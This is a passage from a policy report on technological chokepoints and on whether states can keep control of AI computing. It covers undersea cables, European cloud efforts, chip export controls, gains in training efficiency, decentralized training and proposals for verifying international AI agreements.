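
Other new cables have also had trouble avoiding chokepoints. The planners of SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France, hoped to bypass the Red Sea by landing in Bahrain and crossing Saudi Arabia. Then the war with Iran made the Gulf dangerous as well, and Mauldin says this plan appears to be delayed too.

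After American pressure, the contract to build the SeaMeWe-6 undersea cable went to the American company SubCom instead of China's HMN Tech. China's three state-owned carriers then left the project and started a rival cable.

### Europe builds clouds on American chips

European governments mostly fear a cutoff that hasn't happened to them, though Microsoft's part in the International Criminal Court dispute made it easier to imagine. In 2019, Germany and France launched Gaia-X, a project to make European cloud services work together. It mainly produced standards rather than computing capacity, and American companies joined it. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimates that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and had barely changed by 2025. Their sales grew, but American providers' sales grew faster.

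The EU's plans for AI computing are larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Owning these would protect Europe against an American company closing its account, but not against American export controls, because the chips will probably come from Nvidia. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that opened in September 2025 as Europe's most powerful, already runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

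### When allies object

Countries can object to controls faster than they can build their own alternatives. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close partners buy American AI chips fairly freely while limiting most other countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18. The European Commission protested the day the rule was announced, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which was not among the 18, also objected.

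Four months later BIS gave up enforcing the rule, partly because it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". American chip companies had also opposed the rule, and a new president had taken office, so the allies were not solely responsible for the reversal.

The United States added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026 but published no country-by-country evidence of diversion, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether these countries will buy fewer American chips. Governments and companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

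Malaysia's earlier behaviour suggests it will try to satisfy both sides. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips. Singapore had already charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Both countries were put on the list even though they had helped with enforcement, which gives other governments less reason to help.

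### How long a substitute takes

Farrell and Newman argue that networks like these reinforce themselves in the short and medium term, but that a state that uses a chokepoint also encourages others to escape it. The first modern case involving rare earths shows both effects. In 2010, Japan accused China of holding back shipments during a dispute over a fishing boat, and China denied doing so. Japan then financed the Australian company Lynas, which was producing rare earths by 2013. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade.

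| Chokepoint | Used or feared from | First substitute | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraph cables, for Germany | 1899 | 1900 | Britain cut most German cables in 1914 |
| American ban on cables to Cuba | After 1959 | 2013, via Venezuela | Second cable only in 2023 |
| Chinese rare earths, for Japan | 2010 | About 2013 | Still about 60% from China a decade later |
| American landing points, for Brazil | 2013 | 2021 | Region still the most exposed to American cable owners |
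| American cloud companies, for Europe | 2018 (CLOUD Act) | European providers already existed | About 15% of the European market |
| American AI chips, for China | 2022 | Huawei's chips already existed | Chinese chips under 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |

A cable is a single project with a known price, so a determined government can have one within a few years. Replacing Nvidia also means replacing TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, and American controls slow that work. Europe's cloud companies work well enough, but customers have little reason to switch to them until something goes wrong.

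It is harder to tell how much using the chokepoint sped up the development of substitutes. Brazil was planning its cable before Snowden's leaks, and China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. In both cases the pressure sped up an existing plan. China's order to keep foreign chips out of state-funded data centres could speed up substitution more than the American controls alone, because it gives Chinese chipmakers buyers who aren't allowed to go back to Nvidia.

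## Is state control over AI computing getting weaker?

Training a model with a given ability takes fewer chips each year, so states are gradually losing the power to keep that ability out of everyone's reach. It is much less clear that they are losing the power to stay ahead of rivals or to stop the largest projects, which still need data centres that use as much electricity as an aluminium smelter.

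### The argument that a window is closing

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to stop AI development before they decide to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to stop AI development. According to the summary in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, countries would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

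Barnett's argument has five main steps:

1. Stopping the training of a dangerous model is much easier than stopping its use. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few can run the result.
2. A ban on training works only if inspectors can find the chips, and if nobody can train a dangerous model with the chips they miss.
3. Both conditions are weakening, because chips are spreading to more places, developers need less compute for the same ability, and new methods let scattered chips train one model.
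4. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors would then have to watch every cluster that could run it.
5. Much of this is hard or impossible to reverse, and governments may not know that they have passed the point of no return until afterwards.

Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips now, even if they never use the information to stop anything.

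The argument depends heavily on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could substantially speed up the development of a harmful model, or that somebody could modify to do so. Including these models makes the deadline much earlier than counting only directly harmful ones would. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so a government can't use the argument to work out how long it has.

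### Ten thousand chips, then 280

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the test results of 179 models on a single scale and described a model's ability, C, as

C = k ln F + b

F is the number of operations used in training, k is how strongly ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to keep C constant can therefore cut F by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

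Suppose that training a model with a certain ability today takes 10,000 H100s running for 100 days. A year later it would take about 1,670, and after two years about 280, well below the 760 or so at which the American limit on renting to Chinese companies begins. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the 280-chip run would use just under 10^24 operations, so the MIRI draft would also allow it. After about three and a half years, a cluster too small to require registration could train the model.

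The sixfold rate could be badly wrong. The estimates for the three Llama generations were 5, 4 and 20, and the full range was 1 to 50. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. After two years, the 10,000 chips would fall to about 1,100 at a threefold rate and to three at a sixtyfold rate.

The rate may also be lower for people with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods do little in small training runs and help more as runs get larger. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. But their runs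 used at most 10^19 operations, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the 280-chip run, and the tests were fairly easy. The rate for a developer with a few hundred chips could be anywhere between these results.

### Anthropic's models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing needs.

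Several rules use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, applies to developers that train models above it. The American export category for model weights, which BIS removed in November, used the same threshold and would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic once called 10^26 a reasonable starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers.

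About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. That many chips is still far beyond the reach of a university or a criminal gang. But they would provide only about 4% of the computing planned for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, so a run of this size doesn't need one of the giant, widely watched sites.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The commenter added that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has established.

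A state could try to limit models' ability directly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Tests of finished models avoid that problem, but a government needs the developer's cooperation to run them, which it doesn't need to see a power line.

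### Why training is hard to scatter

During training, each chip processes some of the data and calculates a small correction to the model. The chips combine their corrections before continuing. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that they do this several times a second, so developers pack them into one building with very fast connections.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging a single round of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. The training needed roughly 235,000 rounds, so all the exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

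Newer methods need far less traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing its updates. Sites can reduce traffic further by rounding the updates or sending only the largest ones. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation, and more is wasted as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

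*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from groups of strangers who pool chips over the internet. Linking sites gives a large company more computing power but barely makes it harder to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, each of which would still be one of the largest electricity users in its region.

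Pooling chips over the internet is the greater threat to state control, but by the end of 2025 the largest public training runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. One of these runs produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that performed about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way with similar compute. In 2026 another group finished training Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. The chips used to train it spent 94.5% of their time calculating instead of waiting for data.

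These projects have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest training runs have grown fivefold. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. Anthropic's disclosure makes the gap look smaller, since the largest internet runs were about 170 times smaller than 10^26 operations.

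A state or rich company that wanted to hide its training wouldn't need volunteers. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed some proposed limits using only sites too small to require registration, though the cost rises steeply towards the largest models. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, checking company accounts and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

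### The case that control will last

Better methods also help whoever has the most chips. If everyone can do six times as much with the same hardware, a company with 100,000 chips still has a hundred times the effective compute of one with 1,000. McCandlish himself said compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

Anthropic's spending supports this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. If Anthropic's final training runs are smaller than outsiders thought, it would be unlikely to quadruple its spending each year unless it needed the chips for other things, presumably experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

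The number of chips also limits how much work a model can do. Suppose a server with eight H200s can run 50 agents at once (an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself). One server may be enough for a small group of hackers, but a million agents would need 160,000 chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A state that can keep the newest chips from a rival may therefore deny it more capacity to run agents than the chips' raw computing power suggests.

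The largest sites are impossible to hide. The Abilene site is due to use 1.2 gigawatts, as much as one of the world's biggest aluminium smelters. Inspectors can find a site like that from satellite pictures and grid records. Its owner also can't quietly move it the way many Chinese bitcoin miners moved their machines.

Barnett accepts much of this. Most of the world's AI computing is still in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. Barnett also says that if an ability becomes dangerous only when a model runs on a huge number of chips, it may be possible only in clusters that inspectors already watch.

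### Different aims, different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two aims as one. A government may want to prevent anyone from using AI for a particular purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Or it may want to control the frontier of AI, so that it can keep a lead over a rival or halt the most advanced work.

| Trend | Keeping an ability from everyone | Keeping a lead | Halting the frontier |
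|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute needed for each ability | Harder every year | Little change if the leader gains too | Harder the longer the halt lasts |
| Training over the internet | Harder, since small sites can join in | Little change while it lags so far behind | Harder if small sites go unwatched |
| More chips in more countries | Harder, since one missed cluster may be enough | Depends on who gets them | Harder, since more governments must agree |
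| Growing need for chips to run agents | Little help, since one copy needs few chips | Easier for the side with more chips | Easier to spot large-scale use |
| Bigger data centres | Little help | Easier for the state that hosts them | Easier to find and inspect |

If a state wants to keep an AI capability from everyone, it fails as soon as one dangerous group gets it, and a group that has released weights may not need to train a model at all. Smuggling matters less if the state only wants to stay ahead of a rival, who may still be far behind even with thousands of smuggled chips.

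At first, a government enforcing a halt has to stop only the handful of companies that could train a more advanced model, but it gradually has to keep that ability from everyone, which is much harder. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, the same advance will take a thirty-sixth of the compute two years later, and many more groups will be able to attempt it. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations would then have to fall to about 3 × 10^22 to keep ruling out the same models. Barnett therefore wants a halt to restrict some AI research as well as computing. Inspectors would have to check what researchers are working on, perhaps through regular interviews, and Barnett admits that states may refuse access to classified projects.

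### Where treaty inspectors would look

Most proposals for international verification rely on tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while a data centre's work can be spread across many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits, but engineers must first make it harder to steal the secret key that identifies each chip.

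The proposals differ on how many chips inspectors could safely miss. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would put a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip to check how its owner uses it, and would register factories, chips and data centres. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing to remain and find this tolerable because they are mainly concerned with the most powerful models. They worry more about large stockpiles of chips without the extra processor. The MIRI draft, with its limit of 16 H100s, would allow far less unregistered computing because it is meant to keep dangerous training out of everyone's reach.

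*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry, a record of each change of owner and checks on buyers. It also predicts that any fixed compute limit will go out of date, and suggests lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep the limit tied to what models can do, but each reduction would also make smaller clusters worth inspecting.

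All of these plans assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to open their data centres, possibly including military ones. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Chips are harder to count than missiles, though, and governments have already lost track of hundreds of thousands of them. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by about 45 times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations.

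If every new chip were tracked from now on, today's untracked chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, an untracked stock that is 3% of it today would be less than 0.5% in two years, and its owner would find it harder to catch up with the leaders. But if training efficiency rose sixfold a year, the same chips could by then train a model that would take 36 times as many chips today.
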